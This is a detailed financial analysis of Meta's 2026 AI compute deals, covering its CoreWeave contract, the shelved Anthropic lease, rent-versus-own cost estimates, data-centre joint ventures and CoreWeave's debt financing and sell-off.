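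At $10 billion over two years, the lease would have brought Meta about $417 million a month, a third of the $1.25 billion a month that *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) gives for Anthropic's use of SpaceX's Colossus data center. But that is still $5 billion a year, more than the $3.5 billion a year that Meta will pay CoreWeave on average under their $21 billion contract. At the same price per GPU, Meta would have been renting out over 40% more GPUs than it is getting under that contract, too many to be just a few idle machines.

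On October 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had shelved its plan to lease AI computing capacity to Anthropic, according to Sina's *消息称Meta已搁置向Anthropic出租AI算力的计划* (2026). Meta may have done so because it needed the capacity itself, but a disagreement over price or reluctance to help a competitor could also explain the decision.

Meta sells access to its models, but it doesn't appear to have launched a business selling raw computing capacity by early December 2026. Since July, outside developers have been able to pay to use Muse Spark in their own software, and Meta planned to start charging for messages sent by its business agents in August. Zuckerberg calls this "selling intelligence" and expects it to have a significantly higher profit margin than selling computing capacity directly. Selling access to models also uses computing capacity, which gives Meta another reason to rent.

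### Can a shortage explain both renting and selling?

On the main July call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while considering offers for its own. Anmuth suggested that the purchases might be a stopgap, or that Meta might need different chips for training and inference.

Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", which explained both the outside offers for Meta's capacity and Meta's own need for more. He thought it would be "foolish" to sell all of that capacity for a short-term profit, because Meta could earn several times as much by using it to build AI products. But he also didn't want to make only long-term investments.

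Meta could have had reason to rent capacity while selling its own if it had spare machines in 2026 and expected to run short in 2027. It could then have rented out the spare machines for a few months and taken them back when it needed them. But the proposed lease to Anthropic doesn't fit this explanation well. A two-year lease signed in the second half of 2026 would have covered all of 2027, one of the two years for which Li said Meta wanted as much capacity as it could get. When Black asked her whether Meta was discussing rentals for the near term or for 2027 and beyond, she didn't specify.

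Differences between chips are a more plausible reason, but there is little evidence that they explain this case. Li said on the follow-up call that Meta's workloads have "very different requirements for compute, memory, and networking", and that Meta tries to use the best chip for each. Meta might therefore have some machines that are worth more to Anthropic than to its own teams, while lacking machines of another kind. Neither Meta nor Anthropic has said which chips Anthropic would have used. Since both Meta and CoreWeave use Nvidia's systems, chip differences would better explain why Meta rents Google chips than why it rents most of its CoreWeave capacity.

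The simplest explanation is that Meta could profit from resale, even with no spare capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta rents a GPU from CoreWeave for $5 an hour, and an outside customer offers $7 an hour for a similar one that Meta owns. Meta could rent its own GPU to the customer, move its work to CoreWeave's, and earn $2 an hour more than it pays CoreWeave. It wouldn't need CoreWeave's permission, because it would be renting out its own machine.

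Meta probably did not sign the CoreWeave contract for this purpose. Li had linked the cloud deals to Meta's own growth well before there were reports of a cloud business. The offers may have become too good to ignore only after Meta signed.

A shortage would also produce high offers, so they don't contradict what Meta has said about the industry. But once Meta has committed to paying CoreWeave, it should rent out a GPU for $7 an hour only if its own teams would get less than $7 of value from that hour. If Meta seriously considered leasing out $10 billion of capacity, it must have thought that some of its planned uses might be worth less than the rent it could charge. This is compatible with Li's definition of a shortage, in which every use only has to earn more than it costs, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that Meta urgently needs every machine it can get.

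Meta also had a financial reason to consider selling. Li said in July that it could help Meta "fund our buildout more efficiently". Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $784 million in the second quarter. According to Gerut, it fell to negative $2.1 billion in the third. The Anthropic lease would have brought in about $1.25 billion a quarter. Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so it didn't depend on this money, but the lease would have let it show investors an immediate return on some of its spending.

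Meta's behavior since then suggests it still wants more capacity than it has. It shelved the Anthropic lease in October, and by December it was reportedly close to renting tens of billions of dollars' worth of more capacity from Google Cloud and Crux AI.

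## What does renting cost Meta compared with owning?

Renting probably costs Meta a good deal more per GPU than owning. Owning a Vera Rubin GPU for five years should cost Meta roughly $2.35 to $3.05 an hour, including the GPU's share of the building. The price Meta pays CoreWeave is not public, but if it is $5 an hour per GPU, the $21 billion contract costs $9 billion to $12 billion more than owning the same machines for six years. The extra cost could still be worth it if having the capacity in 2027 is valuable enough to Meta.

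When Meta builds instead of renting, it often owns only part of the data center. Outside investors own 80% of the ventures behind the El Paso and Hyperion data centers.

### The yearly cost of an owned GPU

An owner pays for a GPU up front, uses it for some years and then sells it. To compare this with rent, we can convert the purchase into a yearly cost:

yearly cost = (I − S/(1+r)^n) × r/(1 − (1+r)^−n) + operating cost

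Here I is the installed price, including a share of the building, S is the resale value, r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years of use. Dividing S by (1+r)^n gives today's value of the resale money, which the owner receives after n years. Multiplying the remaining cost by r/(1 − (1+r)^−n) spreads it over equal yearly payments, as with a mortgage.

Some of the inputs come from published figures and others are assumptions:

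- **Installed price: $95,000 to $125,000.** This divides Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt for Prometheus, and the $50 billion that SiliconANGLE cites for Hyperion, by the 400,000 Rubin GPUs that a gigawatt can hold.
- **The building's share: $35,000 of that price.** This is El Paso's $14 billion budget divided among 400,000 GPUs. The calculation assumes that the building loses its value evenly over 20 years.
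- **Resale value of the servers and other equipment: 20% after four years, 15% after five and 10% after six.** This is a guess, since nobody has sold a used Vera Rubin system yet.
- **Cost of capital: 5% for Meta and 9% for CoreWeave.** These are assumed borrowing rates. Meta is large and profitable, while CoreWeave is a young company that has lost money, so lenders should charge it more.
- **Operating cost: $5,000 a year.** At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.5 kilowatts of power costs about $1,750 a year. The rest is an allowance for staff, repairs and insurance.

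If Meta spends $95,000 per GPU, including equipment and a share of the building, and uses it for five years, the building share would still be worth $26,250 and the equipment $9,000. At 5% interest, that combined $35,250 is worth $27,600 today, which leaves $67,400 to recover. Spread over five years at the same interest rate, this comes to $15,600 a year. Operating costs add $5,000, for a total of $20,600 a year, or $2.35 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

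The table gives the hourly cost for the other cases.

| Years of use | Meta, $95,000 GPU | Meta, $125,000 GPU | CoreWeave, $95,000 GPU | CoreWeave, $125,000 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.57 | $3.38 | $2.92 | $3.83 |
| 5 | $2.35 | $3.05 | $2.69 | $3.48 |
| 6 | $2.20 | $2.82 | $2.53 | $3.24 |

The installed price matters most, since raising it from $95,000 to $125,000 adds 70 cents an hour to Meta's cost over five years. Epoch AI's estimate is for a site that probably uses Blackwell chips, and Vera Rubin may cost more per watt, so $95,000 could be too low. The assumed resale value matters less. If the equipment were worthless after five years, the $2.35 would rise by only 19 cents.

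Borrowing rates also understate the cost of capital, because shareholders supply part of the money and expect a higher return than lenders do. With a cost of capital of 10% instead of 5%, Meta's $2.35 becomes $2.77. The calculation leaves out taxes and the interest Meta pays while a data center is under construction.

### The rental price and the number of GPUs

Meta's payments average $3.5 billion a year, or about $400,000 an hour. At $5 per GPU-hour, that would rent 80,000 GPUs running all year.

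CoreWeave's price should be above its own cost of owning the capacity, since it wouldn't knowingly sign a six-year contract that loses money. Meta also received offers for its own capacity at "multiples" of what it had paid, which is weaker evidence for a higher price. If "multiples" means at least twice Meta's hourly cost of owning, the offers were at least $4.70 to $6.10 an hour.

| Price per GPU-hour | Basis for the price | GPUs that $3.5 billion a year would rent |
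|---|---|---|
| $2.70 | CoreWeave's cost over five years, $95,000 GPU | 148,000 |
| $3.50 | CoreWeave's cost over five years, $125,000 GPU | 114,000 |
| $4.70 | Twice Meta's cost, $95,000 GPU | 85,000 |
| $5.00 | Illustration | 80,000 |
| $6.10 | Twice Meta's cost, $125,000 GPU | 65,000 |

A reasonable estimate is therefore 65,000 to 115,000 GPUs, though it could be too high or too low. Li described those offers in July, four months after Meta signed with CoreWeave, and prices had probably risen in between. Part of the order may also be for Blackwell GPUs, which should be cheaper to rent.

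If Meta rents 80,000 GPUs at $5 per GPU per hour, it would pay $21 billion over six years, compared with $9.2 billion to $11.9 billion to own them. CoreWeave's higher borrowing rate accounts for only about 40 cents of the hourly difference. The rest would be CoreWeave's profit, its compensation for risk, and whatever extra it can charge because capacity is scarce.

Meta avoids some risk by renting. CoreWeave pays for construction overruns and will own the old machines when the contract ends. But those machines wouldn't be worth much in 2032. At 10% of its original price, the equipment for 80,000 GPUs would sell for $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, so the risk of a lower resale price can't justify a $9 billion premium.

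Renting doesn't protect Meta from the cost of idle GPUs either, since it almost certainly owes CoreWeave the same amount however much it uses. If Meta used the GPUs only half the time, it would pay twice as much for each useful hour as it would at full use, just as an owner would.

### What a year's head start must be worth

The premium mainly buys Meta time. Suppose CoreWeave's machines run from the start of 2027 and Meta could have its own running a year later. Renting would give Meta an extra year of computing, but Meta would then pay more than an owner would for the next five years.

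If renting a GPU costs p per hour and owning one costs c, renting pays off only if each GPU-hour in 2027 is worth at least p + 4.33 × (p − c). The first p is the rent for 2027. The rest is the premium for renting instead of owning from 2028 to 2032. That premium is multiplied by 4.33 rather than 5 because the five years of payments are discounted at 5% a year.

| Rental price per hour | Required value in 2027 if owning costs $2.35 | Required value in 2027 if owning costs $3.05 |
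|---|---|---|
| $4 | $11.10 | $8.10 |
| $5 | $16.50 | $13.40 |
| $6 | $21.80 | $18.80 |

If Meta rented 80,000 GPUs at $5 an hour each, they would have to produce $9.4 billion to $11.5 billion of value in 2027, about three times that year's rent. Meta's ad revenue was $63 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that value came from advertising, the GPUs would need to raise annual ad revenue by about 4 to 5%, before any other costs.

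This is a lot to expect from one order, but it isn't absurd. On Meta's July call, Li credited improvements to several ad models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks and a 15.7% increase in conversions on Facebook. However, Meta measured these gains itself and achieved them without the CoreWeave order, and a rise in conversions doesn't translate directly into revenue.

The required value depends heavily on how long Meta would otherwise have to wait. If its own machines could start only in 2029, the premium would buy two extra years, and each GPU-hour in those years would need to be worth $8.40 to $9.60 at a rent of $5. But CoreWeave will probably deliver in stages, so Meta may get less than a full year's head start, and the hours it does get would have to be worth more. If Meta waited until 2028, it could also buy a newer generation of chips that provides more computing for the same money.

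The calculation assumes that Meta could replace every rented GPU with one of its own in 2028. If power or chips were still too scarce for that, the contract would look better, because the rented machines would add to Meta's capacity in every year of it. Each hour would then need to be worth only the $5 that Meta pays. The case for a contract through 2032 therefore depends on the shortage lasting well beyond 2027, which Li expects but can't know.

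### How each route reaches Meta's accounts

Buying 80,000 GPUs and their share of a building would cost $7.6 billion to $10 billion, nearly all of it spent before the machines started running. Renting them would cost $3.5 billion a year, so the rent would add up to the purchase price in two to three years.

| Route | Before the capacity is ready | Once it is running | Part of capital expenditure? |
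|---|---|---|---|
| Buying servers or buildings | Firm orders are contractual commitments | An asset, which Meta depreciates over its useful life | Yes |
| Cloud service | A contractual commitment | An expense as Meta receives the service | No |
| Operating lease | A lease that has not started | An asset and a liability, with rent as an expense | No |
| Finance lease | A lease that has not started | An asset and a liability, with depreciation and interest as expenses | Only the principal payments |

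A finance lease is similar to buying an asset with borrowed money. A lease falls into this category if, for example, the tenant will use the asset for most of its life. Other leases are operating leases, for which the tenant records roughly the same rent expense each year.

A contract for dedicated machines could count as a lease if it gave the customer control over specific equipment. But Meta includes cloud capacity in its contractual commitments, which it reports separately from leases, so it seems to treat most cloud deals as services.

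Buying, leasing and renting computing capacity all eventually reduce Meta's free cash flow. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) subtracts both purchases of property and equipment and principal payments on finance leases from its operating cash flow. Cloud fees and operating rent also reduce free cash flow, because they lower operating cash flow itself. Renting mainly spreads the payments over more years.

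Meta's capital expenditure was $31.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while its depreciation and amortization were $6.4 billion, up 46% from a year earlier. Much of the capital spending will therefore reduce profit only in later years. The book value of Meta's property and equipment rose from $176.4 billion to $225.7 billion in the first half of the year.

### The $107 billion increase in commitments

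In the first quarter of 2026, cloud deals and infrastructure purchases raised Meta's contractual commitments by $107 billion, from about $131 billion to $237.67 billion. Li didn't say how much came from each.

The increase was fairly typical of the year. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026) reports that the commitments rose by another $112 billion in the second quarter. *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports a rise of $105 billion in the third.

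| | March 31, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual commitments | $237.67 billion | $349.31 billion | $454.5 billion |
| Part of the commitments due in 2027 | $47.65 billion | $81.65 billion | $121.4 billion |
| Leases that had not started | $182.88 billion | $278.99 billion | $355.7 billion |
| Commitments and leases together | $420.55 billion | $628.30 billion | $810.2 billion |

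These are changes in the balance. Meta was also paying for some earlier orders, so its new contracts must have been worth more than the increases.

The $810 billion is about three times the revenue Meta expects for 2026, but not all of it is due soon or meant for AI. According to 金融界, the commitments include electricity for data centers and the manufacture of virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. The leases will start between 2026 and 2036. As of March, their terms ranged from just over one year to 30 years.

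The part due in 2027 is more pressing. It grew from $47.65 billion to $121.4 billion in six months, which fits Li's statement that Meta wanted as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027. That is slightly more than the $115.8 billion in cash that Meta's operations produced in 2025. CoreWeave's average of $3.5 billion a year is about 3% of the amount due in 2027.

Leases have grown even faster than the other commitments. OpenCapital, a financial data site, lists $58.14 billion in Meta leases that had not yet started as of the third quarter of 2025, so the total rose about sixfold in a year. Meta signed about $68 billion of new data center leases in July 2026 alone. BTW Media reports that these leases run for 18 to 20 years.

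News reports in October put Meta's total at about $825 billion, up from about $700 billion in July. The October figure exceeds $810 billion by almost exactly the $14.72 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may have to buy from an unnamed supplier. 东方财富网's *Meta未来五年云服务采购承诺最高达147.2亿美元* (2026) reports that this conditional obligation was still in place on September 30. The July figure probably included the $68 billion of leases that Meta signed after June, so the reported $125 billion rise covers less than a full quarter's growth. The total rose by about $182 billion from the end of June to the end of September.

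### Who owns the data centers Meta builds

BlackRock's funds hold 80% of the El Paso venture and Meta holds 20%. The Meta announcement from July 2026 describes the deal roughly as follows:

1. Meta contributes the land and the unfinished buildings, worth about $2.3 billion.
2. BlackRock contributes about $4.9 billion in cash.
3. The venture pays Meta about $1 billion. This leaves Meta with $1.3 billion in the venture and BlackRock with $4.9 billion, which is close to a split of 20% and 80%.
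4. As construction continues, each side pays its share of the total cost of about $14 billion. Meta's share is $2.8 billion and BlackRock's is $11.2 billion.
5. Meta manages the construction, then leases the whole campus and manages the property.

Debt of $12.5 billion will pay for part of BlackRock's investment. That is more than BlackRock's entire share of the development cost, so some of the borrowed money presumably has another use, such as paying interest during construction. In May, Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported that the financing could total roughly $13 billion, a large majority of it debt. Lenders may therefore be providing most of the money for a building that BlackRock's funds own.

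Without a further promise from Meta, the lease would be risky for the investors. Meta could leave when the first four-year term ends, and few other companies need a 1 GW data center.

Meta therefore guarantees part of the campus's value. The guarantee has a threshold that starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. If the campus is worth less than the threshold and certain conditions apply during the first 16 years, Meta may have to pay the difference. Suppose Meta left after four years, when the threshold had fallen to $12 billion, and the campus was worth $8 billion. Meta could owe up to $4 billion.

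The threshold starts only $1 billion below the cost of the campus, so in the early years Meta bears most of the risk of a large fall in value, even though it owns only a fifth of the venture. The guarantee would also cost Meta the most during a glut of data centers, when it would be most likely to want to leave.

Meta financed Hyperion in a similar way in October 2025.

| | El Paso | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|
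| Partner | BlackRock | Blue Owl |
| Partner's share | 80% | 80% |
| Development cost at the time | About $14 billion for 1 GW | About $27 billion for 2 GW |
| Partner's initial cash | $4.9 billion | $7 billion |
| Debt | $12.5 billion | More than $27 billion |

The debt figure for Hyperion comes from invest24, an anonymous website that collects notes on investments, so it may be wrong. The site also lists about $2.5 billion of equity. Together, the debt and equity come to almost $30 billion, which matches Bloomberg's description of Meta's earlier financing package. Part of Blue Owl's $7 billion contribution probably came from the debt, since it exceeds the listed equity. The 2025 financing can't cover the whole campus, which Meta has since expanded to 5 GW.

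According to the same notes, the Hyperion debt pays 2.25 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds. If that brings the rate to about 6.5%, and the El Paso debt costs the same, recovering $14 billion over 20 years takes $1.27 billion a year, compared with $1.12 billion at the 5% assumed for Meta. Sharing ownership would therefore cost Meta about $150 million more a year, or 4 cents per GPU-hour if the campus holds 400,000 GPUs. The extra cost will probably be somewhat higher, because the equity investors also want a return.

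Even so, the venture adds much less to the cost of a GPU than CoreWeave's premium probably does, because the chips are the largest part of the cost and Meta will probably buy them itself. Sharing ownership of a building is therefore a fairly cheap way to raise money and keep the option of leaving, though it doesn't get Meta any capacity in 2027.

### Meta's cash flow and debt in 2026

Meta's operations brought in about $32 billion of cash in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Its capital expenditure rose from well below that amount to slightly above it.

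| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $32.2 billion | $31.9 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $19.8 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $12.4 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Long-term debt at the end of the quarter | $58.7 billion | $83.7 billion | $80.9 billion |

Meta had $43.59 billion of free cash flow in 2025 but only about $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the fourth quarter could be much worse. Meta had spent $85.8 billion on capital expenditure by the end of September, so it would have to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in three months to meet its full-year forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion. Gerut reports that Meta also expected fourth-quarter revenue to rise to between $73 billion and $76 billion, but this is unlikely to bring in enough extra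 cash to cover that spending.

Meta has already changed how it raises and uses money. It bought back $22.9 billion of its shares in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. It raised $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026. Deutscher reports that in October Meta created a new class of nonvoting stock and announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of shares.

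AI and a legal settlement have both put pressure on Meta's finances. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported that costs and expenses rose by 68%, while revenue rose by 26%. The costs included a $10 billion settlement over the safety of young users. Without it, they would have risen by about 36%, still faster than revenue.

Saving cash is unlikely to be the main reason for the CoreWeave contract, even though Meta doesn't have to buy the machines. Meta had free cash flow of $12.4 billion in the quarter when it signed, and it ended that quarter with $81.2 billion in cash and securities. It can also almost certainly borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave. If Meta only wanted to spread out its payments, it could take a loan and buy the GPUs itself, as long as it had somewhere to put them.

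### Whether these deals obscure Meta's debt

The strategist Larry McDonald has criticized the scale of Meta's off-balance-sheet financing. 金融界 reports that he put it at about $600 billion, up from about $35 billion. In his view, this financing softens the effect of AI spending on free cash flow because it doesn't go directly onto the balance sheet.

McDonald's comparison may exaggerate the growth. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta had $35.27 billion of leases that had not yet started, by OpenCapital's count. The $600 billion is close to the June 2026 total for leases and contractual commitments combined. If McDonald used those figures, he compared leases alone with leases plus contractual commitments. Leases alone rose to $279 billion by June 2026, about eight times the earlier figure, so he would still be right that they have grown enormously.

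Only part of this is debt. If Meta agrees to buy cloud capacity in 2030, the supplier hasn't lent it any money, and Meta will get the service in return for its payments. Leases appear on Meta's balance sheet as liabilities once it can use the buildings. BTW Media points out that leases that have not started are neither current debt nor money already spent. Meta had only about $28.7 billion of operating lease liabilities at the end of June, but this should rise sharply as new data centers open.

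A payment that Meta can't cancel limits its choices much as a debt does, because Meta will still owe the money if its AI products disappoint. Arkolith similarly argues that the commitments raise Meta's fixed costs before it has proved that the new products can pay for them. Meta's long-term debt of $80.9 billion is about a tenth of its $810 billion in commitments and leases, so an investor who looked only at the debt would miss most of what Meta has promised to pay.

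In its defense, Meta says long-lived projects suit long-term financing from several sources. Li said on Meta's July call that the company was using more debt to lower its cost of capital, and had widened its options to include partnerships like the one with BlackRock. Meta also says the El Paso partnership lets it build faster and gives it flexibility. It can leave every four years, but it pays for that option through the guarantee, and the $68 billion of leases it signed in July run for much longer.

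Meta publishes the totals every quarter, but it doesn't break them down by supplier or show how much capacity each lease will provide.

Meta's balance sheet could show only a small part of the rent it is likely to pay the ventures. Under US accounting rules, a tenant counts an optional extension in its lease liability only if it is reasonably certain to use it, so Meta might count only the first four years at El Paso. At the illustrative rent of $1.27 billion a year, those four years would cost about $5 billion, compared with $25 billion over 20 years. Meta may well stay for the full 20 years, because it designed the campus for its own use and would have to find another gigawatt elsewhere if it left.

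## Can CoreWeave finance and deliver the capacity through 2032?

Meta can afford its payments to CoreWeave, but CoreWeave has to borrow billions of dollars before it can earn those payments. It can probably pay for the machines Meta will use, because lenders charge it much less when Meta's fees will repay the loan. It is less certain that CoreWeave can keep up with the rest of its debt until the contract ends in December 2032. The company owed about $47 billion in September 2026, and its interest cost more than its operations earned. Meta is more likely to face late delivery than a CoreWeave bankruptcy.

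### How CoreWeave borrows against a contract

CoreWeave finances most of its large contracts in roughly the same way:

1. CoreWeave signs a customer that commits to pay for several years.
2. A subsidiary that CoreWeave sets up for the deal borrows money, with the contract and the GPUs as collateral.
3. The subsidiary buys the GPUs and installs them in a data center.
4. The customer's fees go into an account for that deal, and the lenders get their interest and principal from it first.
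5. CoreWeave keeps whatever is left.

These loans are called delayed draw term loans. The lenders promise a total amount, and the subsidiary borrows it in stages as it buys equipment, so it doesn't pay full interest on money it hasn't borrowed yet.

CoreWeave arranged one of these loans, for up to $8.5 billion, on March 30, 2026, the day before Meta signed the $21 billion order. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the money is mainly for equipment to carry out one customer contract. The subsidiary can draw on the loan until June 2027 and must repay it by March 31, 2032. CoreWeave doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion back the loan.

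CoreWeave said the loan would pay for services it had already agreed to provide, which fits Meta's September 2025 order. But that order is worth at most $14.2 billion, so if Bloomberg's figure is right, another Meta order must back the loan too. The other order could be the option Meta exercised in March, because that capacity runs until April 10, 2032, ten days after the loan matures.

The lenders have a claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns. From mid-2027 at the latest, the subsidiary must also maintain a minimum debt service coverage ratio: its cash after running costs must be at least 1.15 times the interest and principal it owes. If it owed $2 billion in a year, it would need $2.3 billion, and that cash could fall by 13% before it was unable to pay.

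CoreWeave itself guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts", a term that usually covers things like fraud. If the subsidiary runs out of money for ordinary reasons, the lenders generally can't make CoreWeave pay the rest.

### Why Meta's credit standing matters to lenders

Buyers of ordinary CoreWeave bonds depend on the whole company to repay them. CoreWeave's credit rating is below investment grade, the range for borrowers that seem fairly unlikely to default. Many insurers and pension funds buy little or no debt rated below that range.

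The lenders behind the March loan depend mainly on Meta, which has an AA credit rating, according to *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026). Moody's rated the loan A3 and DBRS rated it A (low). Both ratings are investment grade but lower than Meta's, presumably because Meta doesn't have to pay for machines that CoreWeave fails to deliver.

The table compares three of CoreWeave's 2026 loans. The margin is the interest above a benchmark rate, usually SOFR, which reflects the cost of overnight borrowing in dollars.

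| Loan | Customers behind it | Margin over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion, March | Meta, according to press reports | 2.25 percentage points |
| $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | 4.5 percentage points |
| $4.35 billion, December | Meta, according to press reports | 3 percentage points |

If CoreWeave had paid the 4.5-point margin on the full $8.5 billion, it would have paid about $190 million more in interest each year. The loans differ in other ways too, so Meta's credit may not explain the whole difference.

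An August loan of $2.6 billion also shows how much the customer matters. CoreWeave guaranteed it in full, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), but Moody's and Fitch still rated it below investment grade. The required coverage ratio was 1.35, so cash could fall by 26%, instead of 13%, before it no longer covered the debt payments. Lenders seem to have valued a contract with Meta more than a full guarantee from CoreWeave.

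CoreWeave arranged the December loan after its shares and bonds fell sharply. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports that investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the loan, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports more than $8 billion. This demand let CoreWeave reduce the margin by a quarter of a point during the sale, but it still paid a higher margin than in March. So Meta's backing reduces the effect of investors' doubts about CoreWeave but doesn't remove it.

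Faisal links the December loan to the September 2025 order. The $21 billion order seems more likely, because a six-year loan would mature around December 2032, when that order ends. The September order ends a year earlier. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that worked on the August loan, notes in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) that the contracts behind CoreWeave's earlier loans lasted until the debt matured.

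Meta's two large orders may need 200 to 400 megawatts, which would cost $7.6 billion to $15.2 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt for Prometheus. The two Meta-backed loans total up to $12.85 billion, so they could cover most or all of the equipment if they are for those two orders.

### What CoreWeave's April borrowing cost

Loans to subsidiaries can't cover all of CoreWeave's spending, so the parent company also borrows without pledging any particular contract or equipment as collateral. In April 2026, alongside the Meta contract, it proposed $3 billion of convertible notes and issued $1.75 billion of senior notes at 9.75% interest. Fortune (2026) reports that strong demand led CoreWeave to enlarge its bond offering.

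A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares at a set price. Investors accept a lower interest rate in return for a chance to profit if the shares rise. If they exchange their notes, CoreWeave doesn't have to repay the loan, but its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. If the shares stay below the set price, CoreWeave has to repay the notes in cash.

The senior notes give a clearer measure of risk, since they paid nearly 6 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds. The fixed-rate part of the March loan cost about 5.9%, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). That was 2 points more than Treasuries, which were therefore yielding about 3.9%.

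Investors want that extra interest partly to cover the losses they expect from defaults:

yearly chance of default ≈ extra interest ÷ share of the money lost in a default

If the noteholders would lose half their money in a default, 6 percentage points of extra interest would cover a default risk of about 12% a year. Investors probably thought the risk was lower, because part of the extra interest is their reward for taking the risk. The same calculation for the March loan gives a default risk of 4% a year, and its lenders should lose less in a default because they have collateral.

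In April, Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Fortune that financing "should not be a bottleneck" for the growth of companies like CoreWeave. He pointed to the falling interest rates and improving ratings on the company's loans. Six months later, CoreWeave's unsecured borrowing had become much more expensive.

### The sell-off in autumn 2026

On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5%, and its bonds fell for a second day. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) found no single clear cause. US inflation for September was higher than expected, which briefly pushed the 10-year Treasury yield above 5.3%. Chip stocks had been falling for six days, and several AI companies had delayed plans to go public. Intrator told employees in a memo that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

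The next day, the yield on bonds CoreWeave had issued in April, probably the 9.75% notes, passed 16%, as BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports. A bond's yield is the return an investor would earn by buying it at the current price and holding it until it matures, so the yield rises when the price falls. A five-year bond that pays 9.75% yields 16% when it costs about 80 cents per dollar of debt.

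Investors can also insure against a default with a contract called a credit default swap. By mid-October, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $1 million a year. BNN Bloomberg reports that this price implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

The 63% chance of default matches the result of a common formula if lenders would recover half their money. If they would recover only 20%, each default would cost the insurer more, so the same price would imply a 47% chance. The price also includes the insurer's reward for taking the risk, so 63% is probably higher than investors' real estimate. Even so, the doubling over a year shows that investors had become much more worried.

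The sell-off made new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave but didn't raise the interest on bonds it had already sold. Borrowing $5 billion at 16% instead of 9.75% would cost about $310 million more a year. John Atkins of PitchBook told Phillips and Peck that investors were worried about debt that companies would have to refinance at "punishingly high rates".

CoreWeave's shares had lost more than 40% in the month to November 10, according to Wheatley (2026), *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. They rose more than 5% that evening after the company published its third-quarter results. Its bonds didn't recover as easily, and Faisal reports that they yielded 18% in late November.

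### CoreWeave's third-quarter results

CoreWeave's revenue grew quickly in 2026, but so did its interest costs. *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the third-quarter figures from the company's results release and quarterly filing.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
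| Net interest expense | $310 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $626 million | $709 million |

CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter, after three quarterly losses in a row. That figure excludes interest, which was four times as large. CoreWeave expected interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter.

Higher prices helped CoreWeave's revenue. Global Data Center Hub reports that its prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that older GPUs rented for 30 to 50% more than in the second quarter. This helps lenders, because their collateral is worth more if old GPUs still earn a lot. However, the figures come from CoreWeave's executives, and prices could fall again once supply catches up.

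CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.98 billion of cash, but operating cash flow would have been slightly negative without the $2.13 billion that customers paid in advance for services. However, the amount customers owed for services already delivered had grown by $1.74 billion since the end of June, and CoreWeave should receive most of that later.

CoreWeave spent $9.4 billion on equipment in the quarter, so its free cash flow was about negative $7.5 billion. It covered most of the gap by borrowing. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) gives its debt as $35.6 billion for June, and by the end of September it had reached $46.9 billion. For the full year, CoreWeave expected capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion, about three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion.

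CoreWeave's revenue backlog grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in the same three months. The June figure already included Meta's $21 billion order, so the increase came from other contracts.

### How CoreWeave plans to pay for 2027

CoreWeave said in November that it would stop selling unsecured debt while yields were so high. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal expected the parent company to take on less than $5 billion of new debt through 2027. CoreWeave plans to meet most of its funding needs through loans to subsidiaries, customer prepayments, its own cash flow and financing from hardware suppliers.

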